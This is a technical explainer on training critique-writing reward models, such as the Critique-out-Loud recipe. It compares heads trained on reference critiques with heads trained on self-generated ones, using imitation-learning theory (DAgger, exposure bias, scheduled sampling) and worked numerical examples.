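# Training a reward model on its own critiques, and the risk of self-reinforcing errors

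## How a reward model writes a critique and then scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer's quality. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, which is too expensive and slow to collect for every answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores a second model's answers during training, and the training pushes that model towards higher-scoring answers. In best-of-N selection, which involves no training, a language model produces N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model's mistakes affect the answers that people receive.

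Some reward models write a critique of an answer before scoring it. During training, the scoring part of the model can take as input critiques from a human or a larger model, or critiques the reward model wrote itself. This choice affects which of the model's errors training can correct and which it may reinforce.

### From preference labels to a score

Training starts with preference labels, each a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The judge is usually a human annotator, a carefully prompted language model, or a mix of the two, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

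Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has a large trunk that turns text into an internal state and a language-modelling head that turns that state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). For a conventional reward model, they replace that head with a reward head, a small output layer that turns the internal state into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, puts a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters. The standard method computes the score from the state at the last token of the answer and discards the outputs at every earlier position.

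A label gives an order and no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as a function of the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference:

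reward loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle that asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The equation x = 2/x − 1 has solutions 1 and −2, so the right answer is −2. Of two answers to the puzzle, one gets −2 and the other gets −1 because of a sign error.

To take invented numbers, suppose a reward model scores the right answer 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability of the recorded preference is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the score difference up with a strength of one minus the probability, which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the reversed pair. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores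 of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as the first pair, and a single score means nothing without another to compare it with.

### Why write before scoring

A conventional reward model computes its score from the text in a single forward pass. For the puzzle, the trunk would have to solve the quadratic, or at least test −1, without writing down intermediate steps. Ankner and colleagues argued that this leaves much of the underlying language model's ability unused, because the model can no longer reason in text once the head that produces text is removed. With a critique, the model can put −1 back into the equation, find that the right-hand side is −3, and write that down so the reward head can use it.

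Writing a critique before scoring is also meant to keep the reward model from learning shortcuts. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed and polite, Bradley-Terry training may teach the model to favour detail and politeness even for prompts where neither matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a reasoning step, which leaves the model to pick up surface correlations with the label. *RM-R1* goes quite far in adding such a step. It describes a reward model that writes its own grading criteria for a chat prompt, or its own solution to a maths or coding problem, and then judges the answers against what it wrote.

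A critique can be fluent but wrong, and it then adds a false statement to the reward head's input. How often this happens, and whether training makes it rarer, depends a good deal on the design.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward models into scalar ones, which output a number directly, and generative ones, which write a critique and then name the better answer in words. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes hybrids, which generate a rationale and pass it to a scalar reward model. Hybrids are the most useful for studying self-generated critiques because writing and scoring have separate heads and losses, so one can ask what each head learned from which text.

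### The Critique-out-Loud recipe

Ankner and colleagues proposed a hybrid reward model called Critique-out-Loud, or CLoud. It keeps the language-modelling head and adds a reward head, so the model has three sets of parameters, one for the trunk and one for each head. The trunk and the language-modelling head together make up the critic, which writes the critique.

Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a reference critique of each answer, written by a human or a stronger model. Ankner and colleagues regarded human critiques as the ideal but used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is several times larger than the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models they were training. They told it to think step by step about whether the answer was helpful, relevant and concise, and to point out missing information. They also told it that it didn't need to be polite and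 must not give numerical scores. The large model saw one answer at a time, without the other answer or the preference label, so the procedure does not ensure that its critiques agree with the preference.

Training begins with the critic alone. Supervised fine-tuning trains the trunk and the language-modelling head to reproduce the reference critiques. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token in the reference critique, given the prompt, the answer and the preceding reference tokens.

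The fine-tuned critic then writes a new critique of every answer in the dataset. These replace the reference critiques, while the prompts, answers and labels stay the same. The recipe doesn't filter the critiques at this step, so mistaken ones enter the new dataset along with sound ones.

Only now does the reward head come in, with random starting weights. It trains together with the critic on the new dataset, and the quantity to minimise is a joint loss. With the parameters that each term adjusts in brackets, it is:

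joint loss (trunk, both heads) = reward loss (trunk, reward head) + λ × language-modelling loss (trunk, language-modelling head)

Two losses update the trunk. The reward loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from before, except that each score now depends on the prompt, the answer and the self-generated critique. The language-modelling loss has the same form as in the first stage, but its target text is now the model's own critiques.

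The developer chooses the weight λ. Ankner and colleagues tried 3/4, 1 and 5/4, and settled on 5/4 for the smaller model and 3/4 for the larger. These values are hard to interpret by themselves because the language-modelling loss, as they write it, sums over every token of both critiques. Its size therefore depends on how long the critiques are, and a λ near 1 need not mean that the two terms matter equally. Ankner and colleagues included the second term to preserve the model's ability to write critiques and to keep it from overfitting to producing scores.

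The critiques are already fixed text when the reward head trains, so no gradient (the signal that determines how each parameter should change) runs from a bad score back to the choice of words that led to it. The reward loss can alter what the critic writes in future only as a side effect, by altering the trunk that the two heads share. It does not reward the critic for writing more accurate critiques.

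In use, the reward model writes a critique, and the head then scores the prompt, answer and critique together. Developers can also sample several critiques of one answer and average the scores. The 405-billion-parameter model doesn't supply critiques at this stage, so the recipe replaces its critiques with the reward model's own before training the head. That way, the head trains on the kind of text it will later score. *MuseCritic* (2026), which describes a reward model for songs, also uses critiques from an external teacher first and the model's own afterwards, and gives the same reason.

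### Teacher forcing, and two kinds of error

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite choice for a reward model that judges answers about images and video, training the reward head only on reference critiques. In use, the head reads only the critic's own critiques. To create the reference critiques, human annotators ranked the answers and wrote brief reasons, which OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded under instructions not to add anything speculative. The critic learns to write these critiques. As in CLoud, the total loss adds a scoring term to a critique-writing term, here with equal weight.

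This is called teacher forcing, which means that during training the model receives the correct earlier text instead of the text it would have produced. Zhang and colleagues used it to avoid training the head on noisy critiques early on. Their concern is sensible, because a head that starts with an untrained critic's output might learn to ignore critiques. But this justifies teacher forcing better at the start of training than at the end. CLoud addresses the same problem by fine-tuning the critic before training the head.

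Teacher forcing causes covariate shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in training differ from those it receives in use, while the right output for each input stays the same. Here the input is the prompt, the answer and the critique. The right ranking of two answers to the puzzle does not depend on who wrote the critiques, so it stays the same when the critic replaces the reference source. However, the reliability of the critiques changes. Suppose the calculations described as correct in the reference critiques nearly always are. The head can then do well in training by giving a lot of weight to the sentence "The calculation is correct." A smaller critic may write that sentence about correct and incorrect calculations alike, and the head will still give it the same weight.

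The critic also has a related problem called exposure bias, the covariate shift that arises when a text model trains on other people's text and must then continue its own. During fine-tuning, the critic predicts each token of a good critique from the good tokens before it, but in use it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. If its second sentence accepts the wrong sign in the quadratic formula, it has to write the rest of the critique after the kind of opening that the reference critiques rarely contained. Imitation learning researchers have studied this problem closely. One remedy is DAgger, in which the learner visits the states and an expert labels them with the correct actions.

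A blind spot is a class of flaws that the model's critiques systematically miss or misjudge. Ankner and colleagues print the critique that an 8-billion-parameter CLoud model wrote of the answer −1. The critique first calls both candidate solutions in that answer, 2 and −1, valid, then rules out 2 and accepts −1 as the only valid solution. Neither number satisfies the equation. The critique also recommends that the answer include a check of −1, which the critic had not done properly itself. One such slip is only an error, but repeatedly letting through sign errors of this sort would be a blind spot.

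The scores were still in the right order, with 0.0027 for the correct answer and −0.0149 for the wrong one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means only a 50.4% chance that a judge prefers the correct answer. Outcome-only supervision, which rewards a correct verdict and ignores the reasons for it, would nevertheless count the pair as a success. Li and colleagues point out that this is a particular hazard when the verdict is a choice between two answers, because an unreliable critique can easily accompany the right choice, and training then reinforces that critique.

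Now suppose the reward head trains on that critique. The critiques in training now match those in use, but this one still doesn't mention the sign error. The head may learn from the labels to give less weight to this critic's approval, which helps. To mark down this particular answer for the right reason, however, it would have to find the sign error in the answer itself, guided only by a label that records which answer lost but not why. Correcting a blind spot like this requires information that the model does not already have.

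### Who wrote the answers, the critiques and the labels

Whether a training run contains such information depends on who wrote the answers, who wrote the critiques, and who supplied the labels.

Ankner and colleagues call their training on-policy, which means that a model trains on inputs it produces itself; off-policy training uses inputs from another source. In CLoud, only the critiques are on-policy. The answers came from a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also produced the candidates for the best-of-N tests, so the reward model saw the same kind of answers in training and testing. When a reward model guides reinforcement learning, the model it scores keeps changing, so the new answers stop matching those the reward model trained on, and fresh critiques of the old answers don't fix this. For MM-RLHF, annotators wrote some of the answers themselves, adding correct ones where every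 model had done equally badly and deliberately flawed ones where all had done well.

There are alternatives to CLoud's source of critiques and to teacher forcing. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used the same outside model to write critiques in training and in testing. The critiques therefore match, but the outside model has to run for every score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used no stronger model for critiques. Their model wrote several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional mark from 1 to 10, and they used the preference labels to check them, keeping a pair of answers only if the preferred one had the higher average mark.

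That check is only as reliable as the labels. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used human labels. Yu and colleagues combined human preferences with synthetic pairs, and for the synthetic maths pairs they preferred solutions that reached the correct result. In CLoud, the same 405-billion-parameter model supplied both the reference critiques and the labels, so if it overlooks a flaw in an answer, neither may reflect that flaw. Once the reward model trains on its own critiques, the labels are the only outside judgement of the answers. If the reward model also supplies the labels, the procedure becomes self-training with no outside judgement.

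## What imitation learning says about training on another's states

In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert, such as a human driver. A state is the information the learner has when it acts, and a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A critic is a policy whose state is the prompt, the answer and the critique so far, and whose action is the next token. The field's results about training in one set of states and acting in another therefore carry over to critiques, though their assumptions need checking.

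### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy on recordings of an expert at work to predict the expert's action in each state. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in training. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a policy's own actions influence its later inputs, which breaks the assumption and lets errors compound.

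Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and ε still applies. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε. After that, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound, where J is the expected total cost:

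J(cloned policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Some problems are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every error stayed isolated. The formula matches a chain in which a wrong output makes the next one wrong too, until another error happens to undo the first.

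*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in a self-driving car. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a cloned policy learns to predict braking from its own previous action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A critic can learn to rely on its own earlier judgments in the same way. If an approved step in the reference critiques is usually followed by another approved step, the critic learns to keep approving, even after it has approved a wrong step.

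### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the task with a mixture of expert and learner. At each step, the expert acts with probability β and the current policy acts with probability 1 − β.
2. Record what the expert would do in every state visited, whoever was acting.
3. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
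4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

After N rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation runs, which need not be the last one.

In the first round β is normally 1, so that round is plain behaviour cloning. A developer may lower β gradually afterwards, because early policies' mistakes lead to states that a better policy would never reach, and labelling them wastes the expert's time. The theory only requires the average of β over the rounds to approach zero. Ross and colleagues found that setting β to zero right after the first round often worked best.

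The guarantee for the best policy in the sequence is

J(DAgger policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

provided that the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy available to the learner, averaged over the states visited in all N rounds. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

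The proof behind the linear term replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. The disagreement rate is now measured on the states the learner itself reaches, so it can't suddenly get worse in unfamiliar ones.

The bound is linear only if u is a small constant, as it is when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake makes recovery impossible, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Some evidence suggests that a strong expert does recover when the expert is a language model. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model acts and a stronger teacher scores every token. In its experiments, the teacher took over from states late in the student's episodes, where the untrained student disagreed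 most with the teacher. The teacher could still finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same states. Recovery may be even easier in a critique, since a good critic can write at almost any point that the step it just approved is wrong.

A less obvious limit is ε_N, which differs from the ε of behaviour cloning because the same network must now do well on a wider range of states. The theorem does not guarantee that ε_N is small. DAgger brings the learner close to the best policy it could have learned for the states it visits. If that policy always misses a certain flaw, the learner will miss it too.

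### When cloning is good enough

Behaviour cloning often works well in practice, which the quadratic bound does not explain. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the easiest, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data drives ε to zero and leaves no error to compound. They found that common benchmarks were of this kind and plain cloning did very well on them. In the hardest, the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Only asking the expert about those states can then prevent quadratic growth in error.

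Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the "Goldilocks" regime. The network still cannot represent the expert's policy, but the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Cloning then does worse than the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. They think this case is common in robotics, and show that recorded demonstrations and a simulator are enough to remove the factor C.

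I would put critics nearer the hard case, at least where it matters.

Suppose that reference critiques approve a wrong step once in 10,000 and a smaller critic's critiques do so once in 20. Critiques containing such an approval are then 500 times as common in use as in training, so C is at least 500.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned the quadratic account more broadly. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models, and compared whole runs instead of single actions. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, the chance that learner and expert disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The analysis can therefore pass from the expert's states to the learner's without any penalty. With n demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in reward is, with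 probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward for a run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the run does not appear. If the only reward comes at the end, as when someone judges a finished critique, R stays the same however long the critique is. If every step has its own reward, R grows with T, and so does the shortfall, but only linearly.

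The older bound still holds when all we know about a policy is ε. Training with the logarithmic loss gives stronger control because it limits the chance of going wrong anywhere in the run. This result requires a network that shares its parameters across steps, as transformers do, and that can represent the expert's policy. Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, does better across all sets of policies.

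The second condition is doubtful for an 8-billion-parameter critic that imitates a 405-billion-parameter model. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of misfit bring back the dependence on length. In their experiments, the shortfall stayed flat as runs grew longer in a walking simulation and an Atari game, but it rose in a text task where the model had to close brackets in the right order. They think it rose because longer strings require a more complex policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that next-token prediction can get worse with length when the model class does not contain the target.

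Some of that deterioration has causes other than a mismatch between training and use. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a rare kind of input makes up 1/H of the data, where H is the length of the text. Because the logarithmic loss adds up over every token, a badly fitted rare input can outweigh the common ones, so training fits the rare input and fits the common ones worse. The error then exceeds the best achievable by a factor proportional to H, even with unlimited data. An efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to the square root of H, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the same class can do better in general. So if a small critic's long critiques are worse than its short ones, exposure bias may be only part of the reason.

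### Scheduled sampling, and targets that no longer fit

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) made the connection with text precise by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. This suggests a version of DAgger for text, and scheduled sampling was an early attempt at something similar.

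In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained a model by randomly choosing, before each token, whether to give it the true previous token or one it had generated itself. The probability of choosing the true token started high and fell during training, much as β does in DAgger. On image captioning, the method raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing tokens at random instead of with the model's own gave 29.2, so most of the gain depended on using the model's own output. A model that always received its own tokens during training scored only 11.2.

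Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but uses different labels. In the algorithm in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), the target at each position is still the original token, even after the text before it has changed. In DAgger, the expert would say what should follow the changed text.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) analyzes the case of a two-symbol sequence. When the model's own sample replaces the first symbol, the target for the second still comes from the original sequence, whose first symbol the model was not given. The model's best prediction is then the overall frequency of each second symbol, regardless of the first.

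Suppose half the critiques in a toy dataset read "Correct. Accept." and half read "Wrong. Reject." If the model samples "Wrong" while training on a critique of the first kind, its target for the next word is still "Accept". If the input is equally likely to be the true word or a sampled one, the target after "Wrong" is "Reject" three quarters of the time and "Accept" one quarter. A model trained to convergence would reproduce these proportions, although "Accept" never follows "Wrong" in the data. If the input were always sampled, the model's prediction for the second word would not depend on the first.

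Huszár calls the procedure inconsistent because it does not recover the true distribution, even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Bengio and colleagues attributed the poor score of the model that always received its own tokens to the difficulty of learning in that setting, but Huszár's analysis offers another possible reason. Huszár speculated that scheduled sampling helped at all because training had stopped well before convergence.

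### How much error accumulates in practice

Arora and colleagues measured the accumulation of errors directly. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it continue each one to a maximum length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text served as the expert. They compared the model's total divergence from this expert on its own text with the total expected if every step were as accurate as it is on human text. They attribute the excess to exposure bias.

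The total grew almost quadratically with length. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most probable token, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error without accumulation, far below the worst case of 512 times over 512 steps. The measurement depends on an expert trained on Wikipedia text by teacher forcing, whose own predictions may be unreliable after the repetitive text that GPT-2 tends to produce.

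They also compared the error per step with the logarithm of perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts held-out text. The correlation was 0.9997 on human text but only 0.40 on the model's own text. A developer who checks a critic only by its loss on held-out reference critiques could therefore miss the accumulation of errors entirely.

Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters, as Jiang and colleagues note, though some continue to measure it this way, for instance in *DistillLens* (2026). Evidence from newer models is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped, on a task that did not need the older ones, but prompting the models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. According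 to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. That is encouraging for critics built on reasoning models. However, the task was to look up numbers and keep a running sum, which is easier to recheck than a judgement about an argument.

### The critic takes many steps and the head takes one

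The critic is the part of a reward model that resembles a driver. Each token it writes is one step and becomes part of its next state. Fine-tuning it on reference critiques is behaviour cloning. All the results above therefore apply to it, including the reassuring ones.

The reward head takes a single step and never sees the consequences of its score. It can still suffer from covariate shift, but its errors cannot compound. For a loss between 0 and M,

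extra loss in use ≤ M × TV(critiques in training, critiques in use)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The bound holds because going from training to use shifts probability from some critiques to others, and the amount shifted is the total variation distance. At worst, all of it moves from critiques with a loss of 0 to critiques with a loss of M. Ross and colleagues use a similar step in their proof to cover the rounds in which the expert still chooses some of the actions.

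When the error is the share of pairs ranked wrongly, M is 1, and the distance is for both critiques in a pair jointly. The Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit, so the bound applies to it only if the gap between the scores is limited.

Critique length still affects the head, but indirectly. The distance between two sources' distributions over whole critiques can be as large as the sum of their differences at each token. If the critic and the reference source differ by at most 0.001 at every token, their distributions over 300-token critiques can differ by up to 0.3. At 0.01 per token, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. This is probably usual for long critiques by two different models.

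The bound is more useful when applied to the information the head uses from a critique instead of the exact wording. Processing a text can never increase the distance, and differences in style that the head ignores no longer count towards it. Suppose the head uses only the critique's verdict on the calculation. If 2% of reference critiques of wrong calculations are favorable, compared with 20% of the critic's own, and critiques of right answers stay the same, the distance is 0.18. The head's error rate on these pairs is then at most 18 percentage points higher than in training.

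### Whose states, and whose labels

DAgger needs the learner's states and an expert's labels for those states. The methods so far differ in which of these they have:

| Method | Source of the states | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert |
| DAgger | Learner, with some help from the expert | Expert, for those same states |
| Scheduled sampling | Partly the learner | Original text, whatever the learner wrote |
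| Critic trained on reference critiques | Reference source | Reference source |
| Critic trained on its own critiques | Critic | Critic |
| Head trained on reference critiques | Reference source | Outside preference labels |
| Head trained on self-generated critiques | Critic | Outside preference labels |

A head trained on self-generated critiques with outside preference labels meets the condition, and Huszár's objection does not apply to it. In scheduled sampling, a changed prefix can make the old target wrong, but a preference label concerns the answers and stays correct whichever critique accompanies them. The developer can therefore replace every critique in the dataset without asking the expert for new labels.

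The expert does not have to be perfect. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who sometimes makes random errors in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Once the error rate exceeds roughly one over the length of the task, the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with that length. Asking the same expert about the learner's own states takes only polynomially many rounds. In their experiments on modular addition and school maths problems, the interactive method was also clearly better when the expert was noisy.

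When the learner does not know the noise distribution, their guarantee requires that errors be neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action. A preference label has only two possible values, so all errors on a given pair fall on the same wrong value, and the labeller must therefore be right more than half the time on every kind of pair. An occasionally careless labeller meets this condition, but one that consistently misses a particular flaw can fail it, because it may be wrong most of the time on pairs that involve that flaw. Collecting more labels from the same source would then reinforce the mistake.

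A critic trained on its own text learns from the right states but has no expert to show it what to write next. When it approves the wrong sign in the quadratic formula, that approval enters the training set as the correct thing to write, and so does whatever the critic wrote next. The preference label only ranks two answers, so it cannot supply the correct next sentence of a critique. To apply DAgger to the critic, a human or a stronger model would have to read the critic's unfinished critiques and write what should come next. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model in much the same way for software agents. After the critic approves the wrong sign, the right continuation would be a sentence retracting the approval, but a critic that learns only from its own text sees that sentence in training only if it already knows to write it.

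## Training the scoring head on reference critiques or on its own

The benefit of training a reward head on self-generated critiques depends on how much they differ from the reference critiques and on how well the head can score an answer without any critique. We can calculate both in an example with invented numbers.

### When the same flag means different things

Suppose that half of all answers contain a flaw and that the head uses only whether each critique flags a flaw. Reference critiques flag 95% of flawed answers and 2% of sound ones. The model's own critiques flag 60% and 15%, respectively.

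Given 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones, the model's own critiques leave 40 flawed and 85 sound answers unflagged, so an unflagged answer has a 40 in 125 chance of being flawed, or 32%. Reference critiques leave 5 flawed and 98 sound answers unflagged, so the chance is 5 in 103, or about 5%.

| | Reference critiques | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 95% | 60% |
| Sound answers flagged | 2% | 15% |
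| Chance of a flaw after a flag | 98% | 80% |
| Chance of a flaw after no flag | 5% | 32% |

A head trained on reference critiques learns the probabilities in the middle column. In use, it scores the model's own critiques, for which the probabilities are those in the right-hand column. When one of these critiques has no flag, the head still estimates a 5% chance of a flaw.

Log loss measures how much this hurts the head's predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the truth, averaged over all answers and expressed in nats. A head that always gives 50% scores 0.69. The head trained on reference critiques scores 0.15 on reference critiques and 0.92 on the model's own, so in use it does worse than if it always gave 50%. The 55 answers in 200 that the critic misjudges account for 97% of that loss, because the head is so confident about them. A matched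 head, trained on the model's own critiques, scores 0.58.

Both heads still classify an answer as flawed when the critique flags an error and as sound when it doesn't, so both are correct on 72.5% of the answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them.

The total variation bound from the previous section holds with equality here. The distance between the two kinds of critique is 0.24, and the first head's error rate rises by 24 percentage points, from 3.5% on reference critiques to 27.5% on the model's own. The matched head's error rate is also 27.5%, so matched training recovers none of that increase. The bound limits how much the error rate can rise when the critiques change, and that rise can be far larger than the reduction from matched training.

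The right verdict on each answer has stayed the same throughout, as the definition of covariate shift requires. The change of critic causes trouble because the head can't check every answer completely and uses the flag as evidence. A head that could check them completely would not need the flag, and the change would not affect it.

Matching starts to affect accuracy once the head has evidence other than the flag. Suppose a cue, such as an unexplained change of sign, appears in 50% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, and within each group is unrelated to whether the critic raises a flag. The cue then multiplies the odds of a flaw by five. After an own critique with no flag, the cue raises the matched head's estimated probability of a flaw from 32% to 70%, so the head now classifies the answer as flawed. The estimate from the head trained on reference critiques rises from 5% to 20%, so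 that head still classifies it as sound. Across all answers, the matched head is correct on 78%, while the other head stays at 72.5%.

This assumes that both heads have learned how much weight to give the cue, but training on reference critiques provides a weaker signal for learning this. With the same numbers, using the cue lowers the best achievable training loss by 0.015 nats with reference critiques and by 0.082 nats with the model's own. A head trained on reference critiques with limited data may barely learn to use the cue, since those critiques already provide most of the information it carries.

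Reward models mostly rank answers, so the example needs a version for pairs. When one answer is flawed and the other sound, the model's own critiques flag only the flawed answer in 51% of pairs and only the sound one in 6%, so the odds that a lone flag is right are 8.5 to 1. With reference critiques the odds are 931 to 1. If the text of the answers points the other way, a head trained on the model's own critiques ranks against the flag once that evidence is stronger than 8.5 to 1, while a head trained on reference critiques does so only above 931 to 1. When the critic flags both answers or neither, the flags cancel and the two heads agree. The mismatch therefore lowers ranking accuracy only where the critiques disagree with fairly strong evidence in the answers.

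Some uses of a reward model depend on the size of the gap between scores as well as the order. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to set how strongly each pair of answers affects a model during direct preference optimisation, a method that trains directly on preference pairs without a stage of reinforcement learning. The strength is

β(δ) = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−kδ)))

where δ is the gap between the two scores, β₀ is the default strength, and w and k are constants that the developer chooses. A score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds above correspond to gaps of 6.8 and 2.1. With k set to 0.5 for illustration, the term in the inner brackets is 0.97 for the head trained on reference critiques and 0.66 for the matched head. A pair that rests on nothing but an unreliable flag would receive almost the maximum extra weight.

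### A grid that separates mismatch from poor critiques

A reward model can do worse in use than in training because its critiques are poor or because the head gives them the wrong weight. To find out how much each contributes, a developer can train one head on each kind of critique and test both heads on both kinds. In the flag example, the results are:

| | Tested on reference critiques | Tested on own critiques |
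|---|---|---|
| Trained on reference critiques | 0.15 nats, 96.5% right | 0.92 nats, 72.5% right |
| Trained on own critiques | 0.34 nats, 96.5% right | 0.58 nats, 72.5% right |

Mismatch accounts for the difference within the right-hand column, which is 0.34 nats with no loss of accuracy. Poor critiques account for the difference between the two matched cells, top left and bottom right, which is 0.43 nats and 24 points of accuracy. Retraining the head on other critiques cannot reduce this second difference. Only a better critic, or a head that is better at reading the answers, can.

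An experiment that fills only the top row measures the sum of the two drops in performance. In practice, the bottom-left cell represents a developer who installs a better critic without retraining the head, which then gives the new critiques too little weight.

### The on-policy experiment in CLoud

Ankner and colleagues trained both on-policy and off-policy reward models. The on-policy models followed the CLoud recipe, in which the fine-tuned critic replaces every reference critique with its own before the scoring head is trained. The off-policy models minimised the same joint loss on the original critiques from the 405-billion-parameter model. Both kinds of model wrote their own critiques when in use.

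The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, chat-hard, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Off-policy training lowered average accuracy by 5.60 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.03 points for the 70-billion one. On-policy training was significantly better in every category at both sizes, except for chat-hard with the larger model.

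A second test used best-of-16 selection on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard. Each reward model picked one of 16 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the 405-billion-parameter model again acted as judge, comparing the pick with an answer by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Off-policy training lowered the win rate by 3.31 points for the smaller reward model and 1.56 points for the larger.

These losses are large next to what critiques bring in the first place. The on-policy models beat conventional reward models by 4.65 and 5.84 points on RewardBench and by 1.84 and 0.89 points of win rate. Subtracting one set of differences from the other gives the position of the off-policy models relative to having no critiques:

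| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | about 1 point below | about 2.8 points above |
| Best-of-16 win rate | about 1.5 points below | about 0.7 points below |

In three of the four comparisons, a reward model that wrote its own critiques but had a head trained on reference critiques did worse than a model that wrote none. Some of these gaps are small, and Ankner and colleagues trained each model with only two random seeds, but the results match the flag example, where the mismatched head has a worse log loss than a coin flip. A head trained on the model's own critiques should, with enough data, never do worse than one without critiques, because it could learn to ignore them.

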